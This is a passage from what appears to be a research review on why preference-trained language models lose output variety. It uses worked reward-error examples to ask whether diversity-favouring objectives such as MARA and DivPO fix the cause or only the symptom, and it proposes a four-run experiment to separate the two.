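DivPO produced more varied stories than DPO, with slightly lower scores, but they were more varied than the starting model's stories only when they also scored slightly below them. The variety measure counts different words, so it is weak evidence of how much the plots varied.

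### What a successful repair can prove

MARA and DivPO both directly favour less common answers, so they would increase variety whether it was lost through reward errors, the objective, narrow preferences or fine-tuning. Verbalized sampling also increases variety, without changing the reward or the objective. A successful repair shows that variety is recoverable, but it can work without addressing the cause of the loss.

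In the four-answer example, the true rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. When the reward model overrates the first answer by 0.5 points, ordinary training at β = 0.1 leaves an effective number of 1.04 answers, compared with 2.04 under the accurate reward. Using MARA with a threshold of 1 raises the number to about 2.00, even with the reward error still in place. Because MARA restores the answer that the error removed, someone who saw only that it worked might wrongly blame the objective for the lost variety.

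If the reward model instead overrates the third answer by 0.6 points, MARA with the same threshold gives equal probability to the first three answers. The policy is then more varied than under a correct reward, but its average true reward is 0.83, compared with almost 1.00 under the correct reward, because a third of its answers are worse than the best available. Evaluations of both variety and quality therefore need a more reliable measure than the training reward.

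A repaired reward can mislead in the opposite way if the repair shrinks all the score gaps. Smaller gaps preserve variety even if every original gap was correct, so this comparison also needs matched reward scales.

The main prediction therefore remains untested for text. Coste et al. showed that a better reward can raise the gold score but did not measure variety. GX-Chen et al. and Lanchantin et al. measured variety but kept the original reward model. The image study supports the error account more directly, although its corrected model also moved less towards the original reward.

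None of these studies combined a repaired preference reward with MARA or DivPO in a language model. The closest is *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains a model on two rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Used alone, one reward makes answers longer and more random, while the other makes the model's word choices collapse. The method uses both and adds an extra KL penalty to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the collapse. The paper does not use a reward model trained on preferences, so it does not test the effect of correcting one.

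A direct test would train the same starting model four times: with the ordinary reward and objective, with only the reward repaired, with only the objective changed, and with both changes. The repaired reward could come from an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, further trained against known style biases, and the changed objective could be MARA. If reward-model errors cause most of the loss of variety, repairing the reward alone should recover most of it at the same β and reward scale. If the objective causes most of the loss, the outputs of that run should remain narrow. Human ratings would show whether the run with both changes produces a wider range of good answers or just more bad ones.
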